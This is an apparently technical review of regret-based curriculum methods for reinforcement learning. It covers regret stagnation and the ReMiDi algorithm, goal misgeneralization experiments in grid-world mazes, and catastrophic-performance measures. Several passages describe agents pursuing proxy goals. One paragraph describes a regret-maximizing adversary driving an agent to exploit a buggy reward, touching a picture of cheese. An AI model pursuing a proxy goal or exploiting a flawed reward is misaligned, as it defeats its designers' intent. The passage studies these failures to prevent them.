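Even an exact measure of regret can lead to poor training if the agent cannot see everything about the level. Beukman and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden on the left or the right. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is toss a fair coin, which has an expected return of 0, while an agent that knew the goal's position would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and more training cannot reduce it.

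Suppose the simulator can also produce ordinary mazes, where the highest return is 0.9. An agent that fails every ordinary maze has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, so if it tosses a coin in the T-mazes, it still has the lowest possible max regret. The adversary keeps choosing T-mazes, where regret is highest, so the agent never learns to solve the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

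Their remedy adds further rounds of training:

1. Minimize max regret over all levels, and record which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. Minimize max regret over the remaining levels by changing the policy's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Add the levels used in this round to the record, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level.

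In the example, step 2 keeps the agent's coin toss in the T-mazes unchanged. Ordinary mazes look different, so the agent can then learn to solve them. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still achieves minimax regret over all levels, and that no round raises the maximum regret over the remaining levels.

Minimizing max regret afresh after each observation can lose the original guarantee. Suppose an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after a signal that is right 99% of the time. Always following the signal has an expected return of $98 on either level, compared with $100 for an agent that knows the level, so its max regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. An agent that minimizes max regret from that point ignores the signal and tosses a coin, which raises the max regret of the whole policy to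 $100.

Beukman and colleagues tested their algorithm, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for choosing that lever or −1 for choosing another. On the other levels it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing has an unavoidable regret of about 19.7, while pulling a random lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only about 2. Prioritized level replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on the guessing levels and failed to learn to use the visible answers. ReMiDi learned to choose correctly whenever the answer was visible. Both policies achieve minimax regret, so that criterion alone gives no reason to prefer ReMiDi's policy.

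Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this problem, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major obstacle in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy could do well on every level and partly because the usual regret estimates are imperfect. ReMiDi also requires determining which observations could have come from earlier levels, which is easy in a small game but may be impractical elsewhere.

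### A proxy goal that usually agrees with the true one

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to counter goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner during training. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead, a proxy goal that works until the cheese is somewhere else.

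A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the whole level.

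Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider policies within ε of the best value of each objective. They prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose average training return is within ε of the maximum but which, after deployment, is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC of the true return.

The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. Suppose one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing and ε is 0.01. The policy loses nothing on the other 999 levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most 0.001, which is below ε. If every level after deployment is distinguishing with C = 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9 on average. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy, and whether it does depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily.

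The theorem for minimax regret is that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum has a true return within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels at deployment. The minimum is zero because the agent sees the level, so the policy loses at most ε on each level and therefore at most ε on any average of levels. The converse also holds.

Using the same ε for both objectives overstates the advantage of regret, because coming within ε of the optimum on every level is much harder than doing so on average. An averaging method could give the same guarantee if it were accurate enough. For a level with a training probability of one in 100,000, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would require an average return within 0.0000001 of the optimum. The practical advantage of regret is that the adversary can show the agent such a level much more often.

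If the agent cannot see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest average regret possible after deployment. In the T-maze example, the minimax regret is 1, but an agent deployed only on ordinary mazes could achieve zero regret. The theorem then guarantees a return within 1 + ε of the best possible, which is uninformative when the best possible return is at most 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues for such cases.

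### Three grid worlds

They tested the theory in three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, where the agent always sees the whole maze.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
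| Keys and chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with none and with only distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. For each regret-based method, they tried two estimates of the highest possible return: the best return achieved so far on the level, and the exact optimum from a search algorithm written for these mazes.

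Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal unless levels that distinguished it from the true goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, or about 1% in the dish world. These agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and earned high proxy returns on the others, so they were not simply incompetent. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact optimal returns learned the true goal in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

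Some of this advantage could come from extra computation. In the two cheese worlds, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because the program also had to play levels to score them. But in the dish world, domain randomization was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The main failure was in the keys and chests environment, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the best return so far. When a level has only three chests, an untrained agent rarely opens several by chance. If it has never opened more than one on that level and still opens one, the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret may be close to the reward for two chests. The adversary therefore missed the levels that the agent most needed to practise. This affected ACCEL more than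 prioritized level replay, apparently because ACCEL's edits let it follow the wrong estimates further. ACCEL succeeded in the same environment when it used exact optimal returns.

The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so no method could find any if the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, agents trained with ACCEL learned the true goal even when that share was zero. The developer need not know the proxy goal, but the simulator must be able to produce situations that expose it. Some regret-trained agents still failed when the cheese was in particular places.

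### When the reward itself is in doubt

Both theorems assume that the reward signal is reliable on the rare distinguishing levels. They show how to make an agent pursue a known reward everywhere, but not what it should do when the reward is uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a designer who forgot about lava, but leave this problem to future work.

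Regret-based training could make a mistake in the reward more harmful. Suppose that on one level in 1,000, a programming error rewards the agent for touching a picture of cheese instead of the cheese itself. If training levels were chosen at random, the agent might never learn to do this. An adversary that maximizes regret would keep choosing such levels, because the agent was missing a large reward there, until the agent learned to touch the picture.

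One possible extension would let the adversary choose both a level and a reward hypothesis from a feasible set R. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already lets the reward depend on the level, but each environment still has a single fixed reward function. If the agent could not see which hypothesis was true, it would have to hedge between them, as in an IRMDP. The adversary might then keep choosing levels where the hypotheses conflict most, and learning could stall as it does with T-mazes. Someone would also have to supply R, for instance by inferring it from designers or demonstrators.

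A different objection concerns regret as a measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a shortfall from the optimum cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster, and list Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who use this measure. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a very simple sequence of states that is unrelated to what people want, such as a city-building game in which every block is random. An agent's expected return V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

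V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In the grid example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 has undone half of the benefit and is ½-catastrophic. No return can exceed 10, so the agent's expected regret is at most 6.1. In an environment with a baseline of zero, an agent with the same regret and return would be better than no agent.

These reference values are averages over the designer's uncertainty about the rewards, so they require a probability distribution, which minimax regret does not. The two approaches can still be combined. If a policy's max regret is δ and the best policy for each hypothesis beats the baseline by at least δ, then deploying the policy does not lower the expected return under any hypothesis. Checking this condition requires the baseline's return under each hypothesis, which max regret does not provide.
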